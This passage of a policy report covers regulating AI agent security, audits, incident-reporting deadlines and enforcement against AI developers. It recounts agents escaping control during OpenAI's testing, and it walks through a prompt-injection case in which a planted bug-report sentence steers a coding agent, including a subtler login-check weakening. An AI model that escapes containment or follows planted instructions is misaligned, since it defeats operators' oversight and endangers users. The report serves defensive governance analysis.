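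An inspector should run an unannounced drill and measure the time from the alert to the agent's last call. A second drill should switch off the monitor to check that the agent also stops when nobody can see it. The company then has to test the barriers before restarting, because repairing the known flaw isn't enough, as OpenAI's experience after 5 July shows.

### Official texts on agents

Most official texts written specifically about agents are advice. CISA (2026) announced the six agencies' document on 1 May as joint guidance. In October, the US government added ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) describes them as voluntary. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists among them minimal access, a strict egress list, a monitored gateway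 for permitted traffic, shutdown policies and containment checks before a restart.

| Text | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Design, deployment and operation of agents | Advice |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Incidents while training and testing agents | Advice |
| UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | Security of AI systems in general | Advice |
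| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 15 | Automatic logs, a way for people to stop the system, resistance to attack | Binding on high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses |
| NIS2 | Security of all systems used to provide the service | Binding on covered companies |
| FedRAMP | Weaknesses in certified cloud services, including their agents | Binding through certification |

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, so its duties depend on how an agent is used. If the EU hospital's triage tool could reorder the waiting list itself, the hospital would need logs and a way to stop the tool. An agent that only writes software would usually fall outside those three articles, although NIS2 would still cover it at a large enough company. The advice in the table can also become binding if a customer writes it into a contract.

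A drafter should be careful about copying the October document's definition of a "control incident", because a rule that used it alone would leave out prompt injection. The definition covers significant actions that breach the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. It includes the Hugging Face attack but not a planted ticket that makes an agent delete records, because an attacker gave that instruction.

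More detailed US standards may take time. NIST's AI centre, then called CAISI and now CAISSI, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It asked for comments on agent security and identity, with deadlines in March and April, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. The law firm Pillsbury thinks the work may eventually influence procurement and what regulators expect. But by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

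### The example service's coding agent

The example service also has an agent that repairs bugs in its inference software. When an engineer assigns it a bug report, the agent reads the code, edits a copy in a sandbox, runs the tests and proposes a change. It does 40 jobs a day, each taking 30 minutes and about 150 tool calls.

The six agencies advise companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Writing software for machines that hold secret weights doesn't fit that description. The company accepts the risk but doesn't let the agent install anything, so every change still has to pass the release gate.

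| Control | Setting for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Inventory | Six tools: read code, edit one copy, run tests, fetch packages, read the assigned report, search documentation |
| Outside tool servers | One, the documentation search; the runtime blocks it if its tool description changes |
| Credentials | One code project, one copy of the code, one hour |
| Egress | The code system, the company's package store and the documentation search; no route to the weight store or inference servers |
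| Approval | New outside packages, deletions, and changes to tests or release settings |
| Logs | Separate storage that the agent can't write to |
| Stop | Automatic after any attempt to reach an unlisted address; a drill every three months |

The package store holds only packages that the company has checked. It can't fetch others from the internet, so the agent can't use it to reach the internet indirectly. The documentation search, however, sends text to an outside company, so the runtime limits each job to five searches of 200 characters, or 1,000 characters in total. At that rate, stealing a terabyte of weights would take 25 million days, but a 40-character access key fits into one search. The company therefore keeps all keys out of the sandbox.

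About 12 requests a day need approval, which takes an engineer 24 minutes at two minutes each. Reviewing all 6,000 daily calls would take nearly 17 hours, even at ten seconds each.

Suppose a customer's bug report contains a planted sentence telling the agent to install a package. The agent requests the package. It isn't in the store, so the request goes to an engineer, who sees that the package has nothing to do with the bug and refuses. The agent tries to download it from the internet instead, but the network blocks the attempt. The runtime then stops the job and withdraws the credential. The log contains the planted sentence, which the security team uses to search for other reports from the same attacker.

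A more careful attacker might use the planted sentence to request a smaller change, such as weakening a login check in the same file as the bug. The agent already has permission to edit that file, so the change needs no new tool, credential, destination or approval. Only the tests or the second engineer who reads the change before release could catch it.

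## Proving compliance through evidence, audits and incident reports

A company should decide in advance what record it will keep for each duty, and store these records together in an evidence file. An examiner who arrives months later has to judge from such records whether the company did its duty. For example, when a second engineer catches a weakened login check, the only lasting record of the review may be a comment in the code system.

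### The evidence file

A record is most convincing if a machine made it at the time and the people it concerns can't change it. An access log in separate storage meets both conditions, while a screenshot that an engineer took the week before the audit meets neither. The example service keeps these records:

| Duty | Record | Who produces it | How an examiner samples it | What would expose a false record |
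|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Names, comments, approval, hash of the build | Code system, release manager | Pick running servers and trace each build to its approval | A running build whose hash nobody approved |
| Recurring scans | Machine list, scan reports, failed logins | Scanner, security team | Compare the list with the cloud bill and the weight store's log | A machine that downloaded the weights but appears in no scan |
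| Repair deadlines | Times of detection, evaluation and repair | Scanner, security team | Pick closed flaws and rescan the machines | An installation time later than the closure time |
| Exceptions | Reason, temporary protection, expiry date | Head of security, release manager | Test the protection behind each open exception | A harmless test attack that gets through |
| Weight protection | Access log, two approvals for each new copy | Weight store, approvers | Pick copies and question both approvers separately | More full-size transfers than approved copies |
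| Limits on agents | Tool inventory, credentials, log of calls | Agent runtime, tool server | Try an unlisted tool and an expired credential | A deletion in the ticket system that the agent log lacks |
| Incident reports | First alert, decision, copy of the filing | Security team, lawyer | Pick alerts that the company chose not to report | A message showing that staff knew earlier |

An examiner who picks a completed repair from the records and checks the machine can find false entries but not missing ones, because an unlisted server has no entry to pick. To find missing entries, the examiner has to start with a running server and look for records of its scans, approvals and repairs. The examiner should also choose the sample, because a company that chooses its own will offer its best records.

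Small samples miss a lot. Suppose engineers skipped the review of 3 of the 60 code changes in a release, and the examiner checks 10 at random. The chance of picking at least one of the three is:

1 − (50 × 49 × 48) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58) = 43%

Checking 25 changes raises the chance to 81%. It is better to check all twelve security-sensitive changes and to sample the rest.

### One vulnerability from detection to closure

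The flaw in the gateway that let a stranger read fragments of other customers' requests makes a good test of the file. FedRAMP requires eleven items on each detected flaw, unless the provider has classified it as an accepted vulnerability. If the company found the flaw in January 2027, its record might look like this:

| Required item | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Tracking identifier | GW-014 |
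| Time and source of detection | 11 January, 09:10, scan with credentials |
| Time of completed evaluation | 13 January, 16:00 |
| Reachable from the internet? | Yes |
| Likely exploitable? | Yes |
| Past and current impact ratings | N3, then N2, now N0 |
| Each completed reduction | N2 on 15 January (gateway rejects the prepared links); N0 on 21 January, 22:40 (fixed version installed) |
| Next planned reduction | None; before the repair, N0 by 25 January |
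| Overdue, or likely to be? | No |
| Other useful information | Advice to the agency's staff not to open unexpected links |
| Final disposition | Removed; rescan on 22 January found nothing |

According to its records, the company evaluated the flaw in two days and repaired it eight days later, well within FedRAMP's 16-day timeframe. The examiner first checks the previous scan, from 28 December. If the same flaw appears there, the company started counting two weeks late, and the evaluation took 16 days, while FedRAMP recommends at most five.

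The examiner then checks when the gateway's program last started. A start time before 22:40 on 21 January would mean the old version was still running in memory after the company declared the flaw removed. FedRAMP's list doesn't include the start time or the name of whoever closed the flaw, so the company should add both.

The examiner should check the N3 rating most closely. FedRAMP says that Class C providers should treat a flaw like this as a reportable incident while it is rated above N3, so a company that wants to avoid reporting has a reason to choose N3 over N4. The examiner should ask for the reasoning the company wrote down when it chose the rating.

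Providers must also send their federal customers a human-readable report at least once a month. FedRAMP recommends that Class C providers publish the same history in a machine-readable format every 14 days. A customer that keeps the old files can compare them with the new ones and ask the provider to explain any detection time that has changed.

### What four kinds of check can detect

In a self-declaration, a company states that it complies. This reveals only what the company knows and is willing to admit, but it creates a statement that an authority can later prove false. California and Illinois forbid large frontier developers from making materially false statements about following their own frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

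In a document audit, an outsider reads the records. This is a good way to find late repairs, missing approvals and rules that staff no longer follow, but a poor way to find controls that don't work despite good paperwork. For example, OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, and a document auditor could have confirmed that without noticing the indirect route through a shared service.

Hands-on testing would have had a better chance, because the tester tries to reach an outside address and sees whether the connection succeeds. The result only shows whether the control worked on the day of the test, but after a theft an investigator may need to know whether it was working months earlier. A careless test can also interrupt the service.

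Permanent outside examiners work at the company all year and can notice a problem while staff are still deciding how serious it is. An OpenAI team saw agents online six weeks before the Hugging Face attack. An examiner who could read the team's messages might have asked why the tests were continuing, whereas a yearly auditor would probably have learned of the problem afterwards. The drawbacks are cost, more people with access to secrets, and the risk that examiners become too familiar with the company to stay objective. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, limits how many years they may stay at one plant for this last reason.

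The example service needs only a yearly document audit with hands-on tests of the egress limits, the weight store and the agents' credentials. Permanent examiners make more sense at a developer whose internal models could cause serious harm between audits.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois' SB 315 is the first US law to require large AI developers to hire outside auditors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first published report could appear well after January 2028.

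Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins both describe an audit of compliance with the act's obligations in general. The text from the Illinois General Assembly limits the audit to "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10, which contains the framework, the transparency reports and the summaries of risk from internal use. The duty to report incidents is in section 15, so an auditor need not check whether the developer filed its incident reports on time. However, the framework must describe how the developer responds to incidents, and the auditor can check whether the developer followed that description.

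The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the audit method and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

An audit of whether a developer follows its own framework shows more about weight security when the framework is specific, because a vague promise gives the auditor almost nothing to test. If the developer has promised two approvals for every export of the weights, for example, the auditor can pick ten exports and check that each has two approvals.

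### California's registry of auditors

A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030. The delay was meant to give a young industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The enacted law does not include the audit requirement.

In September 2026 California regulated AI auditors before requiring audits. According to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that day, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the registry. CIO Dive reported that a companion law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models.

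The registry may cover few audits at first. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyzes an early version of the bill, says that its standards apply to audits under state statutes. If the final wording keeps that limit, the standards will not cover audits that companies order voluntarily, and SB 53 does not require any audits.

That could change. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations, not yet binding, for the state to set baseline standards and for companies to undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

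### Whether audited companies have fewer breaches

There is little evidence that passing an audit makes a breach less likely, and what exists comes from outside AI. The payment-card industry has the longest record. Verizon's 2015 report on payment security said that none of the breached companies its investigators had examined over ten years fully met PCI DSS when they were breached. But nearly 80% of companies in the same report failed their interim assessments, so most companies without a breach weren't compliant either. Investigators also search harder, and in the right place, after a breach, which makes them more likely to find failures.

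Passing a security audit doesn't guarantee safety. The US retailer Target said it had been certified under PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, in September 2013, and attackers took about 40 million card numbers from it that November and December.

Kwon and Johnson's *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018) has a better design, because it compares similar US hospitals before and after some of them attested to meeting federal standards for electronic records. Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, with no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose and later fell, while malicious breaches by staff showed no link with attestation. The hospitals did the attesting themselves, so the study provides little evidence about outside audits. Still, the result for malicious staff breaches should worry anyone who protects model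 weights, because dishonest employees are among the main threats to them.

An audit report is decent evidence that a company follows its own rules, but much weaker evidence that a thief couldn't reach the weights.

### What starts each reporting clock

Audits cover the previous year, but authorities need to hear about some events within hours or days. Reporting rules differ in how much time they allow, which event starts the reporting period, and whether the theft of model weights must be reported if nobody has yet been harmed.

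| Rule | Time for the first report | What starts the clock | Do stolen weights count without further harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the incident | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, in the governor's summary of the law | Probably not |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | 72 hours | Learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" | No |
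| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Becoming aware that the model is involved | Yes |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours | Becoming aware of an exploited flaw or a severe incident | Only if the theft involves a product in one of these ways |
| NIS2 | 24 hours | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Yes for cloud providers, if the weights are a trade secret |

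Kodama and Chen list the Code's other reporting deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Unresolved incidents need an update at least every four weeks, and the final report is due within 60 days of resolution. The Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 both require a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available for an exploited flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act, and a month after the fuller notification under NIS2.

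When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. A company can delay "discovery" by postponing the meeting at which somebody would have to conclude that a theft took place. Illinois' wording leaves less room for delay because the 72 hours begin when the facts support a reasonable belief. A developer that operates in all three states should use the Illinois test for all of them and record the time of the first alert.

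California counts theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to AGORA's copy of the act. Illinois uses the same words, and New York's amended law closely follows California's. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model, the developer would not have to report the theft to any of the three states until it led to death or injury.

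The 24-hour rule doesn't clearly close this gap. It applies when a developer discovers that a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft that has hurt nobody isn't yet a critical safety incident, even if the thief is dangerous. A new rule should require developers to report any unauthorised copying of secret weights, and use the harm only to set the reporting deadline.

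*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains why such gaps matter. The law lets companies design their own safeguards and relies on disclosure so that the government can check them and learn what later laws should require, but the state learns nothing from a theft that nobody has to report. The report concludes that California needs to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. The November recommendations would also expand incident reporting.

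### One theft at a large developer, in filing order

Suppose a large frontier developer has signed the EU Code and counts as a cloud provider under NIS2. It also sells a desktop program in the EU that relies on its gateway, so the gateway is part of a regulated product. On Monday 8 March 2027 at 09:00, staff confirm that an intruder used a flaw in the gateway to copy the weights. At noon on Thursday 25 March, they learn that criminals used the stolen model in an attack on a hospital and that a patient died.

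| Latest time | Filing |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 March, 09:00 | Early warnings under the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 |
| Thursday 11 March, 09:00 | Fuller notifications under both |
| Saturday 13 March | First report to the European AI Office, on the stolen weights |
| Friday 26 March, noon | Warning to police or another suitable authority, if more people are in imminent danger |
| Sunday 28 March, noon | Reports to Illinois and New York |
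| Sunday 4 April | Report to the European AI Office on the death |
| Friday 9 April | Report to California |
| Saturday 10 April | First four-week update to the European AI Office |
| Sunday 11 April | Final report under NIS2 |

California can receive its report 32 days after the developer confirmed the theft, and if no one had died, it would receive no report. If the thief had bribed an employee instead of exploiting a flaw, the Cyber Resilience Act might not apply either.

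Several deadlines fall on weekends, so the safe course is to file by the Friday before. California and Illinois allow amended reports, so a developer can file what it knows and correct it later. One person should keep a single dated account of the facts and base every filing on it, because investigators will compare the filings.

The example service has fewer filings to make because its model is below the compute thresholds. A theft would probably trigger only the reporting duties in NIS2 and in its customer contracts.

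### What a published report gives away

An attacker can use an honest account of a company's defences. If the example service published that its network raises an alarm when more than 10 gigabytes leave in a day, a thief would take nine a day to avoid triggering it. Publishing that two people approve each export helps a thief much less, since the thief still has to deceive or bribe both.

California and Illinois let developers redact the documents they publish, but a developer that does so must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An examiner can therefore ask for the original and check whether each redaction protects a real secret or just removes something embarrassing.

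A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law* describes this power under the heading of incident reporting, which could mislead a developer. The redaction clause applies to documents published under the section on frameworks and transparency reports. Incident reports go privately to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests, so developers have little reason to leave out facts to keep them secret. From 2027, the office will publish an anonymized summary each year.

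FedRAMP prohibits providers from irresponsibly disclosing details that would probably lead to exploitation, but requires them to give customers enough information to make decisions about risk. For the gateway flaw, the company can tell the agency the impact rating, the dates and the advice about links, and leave out how to build a link that exploits the flaw.

The evidence file is also worth stealing, because it lists every weakness the company knows about. Illinois lets a developer require auditors to work on its premises and limit their copying and note-taking. Those limits protect the file, but a developer could also use them to deny an auditor the notes needed to defend an unwelcome finding. The company could instead keep the auditor's notes on site in a sealed archive that neither side can alter alone.

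In Illinois, the auditor sees unredacted material, while the attorney general and the state's emergency agency receive the redacted report and, on request, access that is still subject to redactions. A private firm that the developer chose may therefore know more about the developer's weight security than the officials who enforce the law.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Illinois bars any financial interest between the two and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, but the developer can still choose the auditor, set the fee and switch to a more lenient one the following year.

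California's new law bars a registered auditor from seeking or negotiating a job with a company during its audit. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the digest of the enacted version no longer includes this ban. An auditor could therefore start negotiating a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

A shortage of auditors makes the problem worse. Latham & Watkins expects few to qualify in Illinois at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. People also move easily between AI companies and the organizations that scrutinize them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined Anthropic and another the California office that receives incident reports, while an adviser has gone to OpenAI. These moves don't imply misconduct,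 but a strict ban on past ties to AI companies could leave nobody to do the audits.

A field experiment suggests that audits are more accurate when the audited company doesn't choose or pay the auditor and someone else checks the work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) examined pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution.

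Security is harder to measure than smoke, so a repeat test won't always settle who was right. A repeat test would still work for many items in the evidence file, such as whether an expired credential still opens the ticket system. Illinois already plans to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running its law. The state could add the cost of audits to those fees and assign the auditors itself.

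## Enforcing the duty: investigations, fines and loss of certification

An auditor can find a breach, but punishing it takes an authority with legal power over the operator or a customer who can stop buying. Some authorities can fine a developer hundreds of millions of euros, some can only withdraw a certificate, and others rely on laws much older than AI.

### What each authority can demand and impose

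| Rule | Who acts | What they can demand | What they can impose | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | Documents, answers, access to the model | Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | For a fine, an intentional or negligent breach |
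| Cyber Resilience Act | National market surveillance authorities | Technical documents, products to test | Fines up to 2.5% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal or recall | That the product or its maker breaks the Act's requirements |
| NIS2 | National cybersecurity authorities | Inspections, audits, evidence | Orders, and fines with a ceiling of at least 2% or €10 million for large cloud providers and 1.4% or €7 million for medium-sized ones | That the security measures are inadequate for the risk, or a report is missing |
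| State frontier AI laws | Attorneys general | Documents, by subpoena | Civil penalties; up to $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones in New York | That the developer failed to publish, report or follow its own framework |
| FedRAMP | The FedRAMP office | Evidence that the provider follows its rules | A corrective action plan, then loss of certification | That the provider isn't following the rules |
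| BOD 26-04 | CISA | Reports from federal agencies | No fine | That the agency missed a deadline |

The Commission normally starts by requesting information from the provider. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must include its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and a warning about fines for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts. It can then require the provider to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

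The Commission can fine a provider for inadequate protection without showing that anyone stole the weights. It can also fine a provider for refusing access or giving a misleading answer, so it could fine a company that protects its weights well but exaggerates that protection. The provider has a right to respond before the Commission decides and can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

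Under the Cyber Resilience Act, national authorities can order a manufacturer to fix a product. They can sometimes do this even when the product meets every requirement, if it still poses a significant risk. The Act's reporting duties already apply, but its articles on market surveillance and fines apply only from 11 December 2027. Until then, a manufacturer that fails to report an exploited flaw breaks the law but faces no fine under the Act.

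The example service is more exposed to NIS2, which probably already covers it. It generally counts as a large provider if it has 250 or more employees. If an authority's orders to a large provider have failed, the authority can also seek a temporary ban on the chief executive managing the company.

The attorneys general have to persuade a court, but they don't need to prove a theft or an injury if a developer has broken its own framework. Only California can bring such cases before 2027.

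FedRAMP can revoke a cloud provider's certification without going to court or proving harm. A provider that hasn't adopted the new vulnerability rules can keep its certification under a corrective action plan until 7 March 2027, and FedRAMP will revoke it after that. The plan includes a notice to all agencies, so the provider may start losing federal business before the revocation.

CISA can order an agency to repair a server but can't fine the agency. CISA can report it to the White House budget office, which has some influence over the agency's spending. If the example service caused the agency to miss the deadline, the agency would have to rely on its contract, which might let it withhold payment or end the work.

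### Two older routes: false promises and false claims

The Federal Trade Commission enforces a general US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In a deception case over security, the commission must show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. It doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive, or that a law required the security measure the company promised.

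LifeLock, a company that sells protection against identity theft, paid $12 million in 2010 to settle charges by the FTC and 35 states. Among other things, the FTC said that LifeLock had broken a promise to encrypt customers' data. The settlement required LifeLock to run a proper security programme. The FTC later alleged that LifeLock had failed to do this between 2012 and 2014 while advertising that it protected data as well as a bank would. LifeLock settled again in December 2015 for $100 million.

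A company in LifeLock's position today might pay nothing for a first false promise about security, because in 2021 the Supreme Court barred the FTC from recovering money for consumers under the legal provision it had most often used to do so. The FTC can still obtain an order that lasts up to 20 years and requires regular outside assessments. Breaking that order can cost more than $50,000 per violation.

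The False Claims Act covers companies that take federal money. The government must show that a contractor made a false claim or statement that mattered to payment, and that the contractor knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The contractor then owes up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who reports the fraud can start the case and usually receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the government takes over the case.

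MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, paid $4.6 million in March 2025 to settle a case over its contracts with the US Army and Air Force. In January 2021 it had given the government a security score of 104, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. The company didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena. A whistleblower received $851,000. The Justice Department's announcement of the settlement mentioned no theft of data, because the case rested on what the company had told the government.

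The same law could apply to the example service. Suppose its scan of 28 December had found the gateway flaw, but the company told the federal agency it serves that it detected the flaw on 11 January. Invoicing the agency while knowingly hiding the delay could be fraud if the delay would have affected the agency's decision to pay. The engineer who saw the first scan would also have a financial reason to report the concealment.

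### Action against AI developers so far

By early December 2026, none of the investigations below had led to a penalty for poor security of servers, weights or agents.

The European Commission was the first to act, sending AI companies requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, three weeks after the fining powers began. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported them on the 26th. The Commission told reporters that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. According to Mondaq, that figure refers to companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, and a separate set of requests concerned security. The number of developers that had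 to answer questions about security is therefore not public, and may be much smaller.

The security questions directly address weight protection. According to Nemko Digital, a compliance consultancy, they ask how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and how developers monitor its use after release. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but providers can be fined for bad answers, so it would be unwise to ignore them.

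In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures about their agents' attacks insufficient. On 6 November the Office sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which were in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said both had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She said a formal investigation was possible.

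Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, as Constantin reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The Hugging Face attack is a hard case because the Act's duties fall on providers that put a model on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If the Act covers only models on the market, it would leave out some of the most dangerous models during the months when developers test them without the usual safeguards. A court may have to settle this if the Commission imposes a fine over the attack.

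In the United States, the FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. On 14 October it sent both companies civil investigative demands, its form of subpoena, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It asked for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and planned to subpoena other organisations later. If the FTC finds that either company made false promises about its safeguards, it could seek an order like the first one against LifeLock.

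California has gone furthest, serving a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September and suing the company in San Francisco on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, while it removed safeguards during tests and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents from its investigators. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

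The complaint's title page cites two older laws but not SB 53. One is the state's unfair-competition law, which covers unlawful and unfair practices and misleading statements. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, something that harms a community or a large number of people. On the nuisance claim, California argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A ruling under these two laws may do little to clarify what SB 53 requires.

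OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Problems at other laboratories may be a reason to investigate those laboratories too, but they don't affect whether OpenAI's statements were true. At least eight other states are suing OpenAI, but over ChatGPT's effects on users.

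The Commerce Department's export-control order of June 2026 had the greatest immediate effect of any measure on a developer, leading Anthropic to take two models offline. The department had not accused Anthropic of breaking a rule, so the order was not a penalty.

### When a fine costs less than compliance

Take a large developer with €20 billion in yearly turnover. The most that the Commission can fine it is:

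3% × €20 billion = €600 million

California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. If one dollar equaled one euro, the state would have to prove 600 violations to match the EU ceiling.

A developer that considers only money will multiply the fine by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose that adequate protection for its weights costs €40 million a year. The chance below is the chance that the developer is caught and loses the case in a given year. The middle column assumes that the Commission fines the company a tenth of the maximum, since regulators seldom impose the full amount.

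| Chance of paying | EU fine of €600 million | EU fine of €60 million | One California violation, $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €12 million | €1.2 million | $20,000 |
| 5% | €30 million | €3 million | $50,000 |
| 10% | €60 million | €6 million | $100,000 |
| 50% | €300 million | €30 million | $500,000 |

The expected cost of the maximum EU fine exceeds the cost of compliance once the chance of paying it passes 6.7% (40 ÷ 600). For the smaller fine, the chance has to pass 67%. A single California penalty costs far less than compliance even if the developer is certain to pay it, and the state would need to prove more than 40 violations for the total to exceed the cost of compliance.

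The total penalty therefore depends as much on how a court counts violations as on the sum for each. In its suit against OpenAI, California asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants would owe at most $400,000 together. If it instead counted each of 100,000 customers who had read a misleading promise, they would owe up to $500 million.

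Losing a market can cost more than any of these fines. If the developer earns a quarter of its turnover in the EU, a three-month suspension there would cost it €1.25 billion in sales. If savings on computing and other expenses offset half of that, it would still lose €625 million, slightly more than the maximum fine, and some customers won't come back. But the Commission may hesitate to suspend a model that European hospitals and companies depend on, and a developer will count on this.

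FedRAMP's threat to the example service is more credible because the agency can move its work to another certified supplier. Suppose the federal contract is worth $4 million a year after expenses and the new scanning and reporting rules cost $1 million a year. Complying is worthwhile if the chance of losing the contract by ignoring the rules is above 25%. FedRAMP has already set the date for revoking certifications, so the chance is much higher than that.

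These sums leave out what the company would lose in a theft. A developer whose advantage depends on secret weights has a reason to protect them even if no authority ever inspects it. Fines matter more when other people would suffer most of the harm, for instance when agents break into someone else's network.

Proportional fines can also weigh more heavily on small companies, because the Commission's €15 million alternative sets the maximum for any developer with less than €500 million in turnover. For the start-up with $200 million in revenue, that maximum is 7.5% of revenue, two and a half times the rate for a larger developer. The Commission still has to keep each fine proportionate.

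### Limits on what authorities can do

An authority needs specialists to judge whether a weight store is well protected. The AI Office has a scientific panel of 60 experts and, according to Mätzler, has appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Those experts can assess documents, but hands-on tests of a weight store need different skills. Virkkunen said companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Even their honest answers to information requests will then be incomplete, and an authority that relies on them will learn of some incidents only from the victims.

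Proving a theft is also hard, because copying leaves the original weights unchanged and the thief may have edited the logs. If a rival's model later behaves like the original, the rival may have copied the weights or only trained its own model on the original's answers. A duty to maintain a control is easier to enforce, because authorities can show that the control was missing. The California and MORSECORP cases take a similar approach by comparing what a company said with what it did.

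Regulators may be unable to enforce the duty against operators abroad. The EU requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative inside the Union before it sells a general-purpose model there, so the Commission has someone to question. Arab 48 reports that the August requests also went to Chinese companies. But if a company has no money or property in the EU, collecting a fine could take years or fail. Blocking sales still works for a hosted model, but it does much less against a model with published weights, because the Commission can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

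Fines make the least sense for the volunteers who maintain much of the software on an inference server. If an authority fined the unpaid author of a package for a late repair, the author would probably stop maintaining it. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover open-source software supplied outside a business, and it exempts from fines the foundations and other "stewards" that support open-source projects. A company that puts such a package into a product it sells remains responsible for the product's security. An operator that chose to keep running the inference framework Sarathi-Serve should be held responsible for the framework's unrepaired flaw.

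## Deciding how specific a new requirement should be

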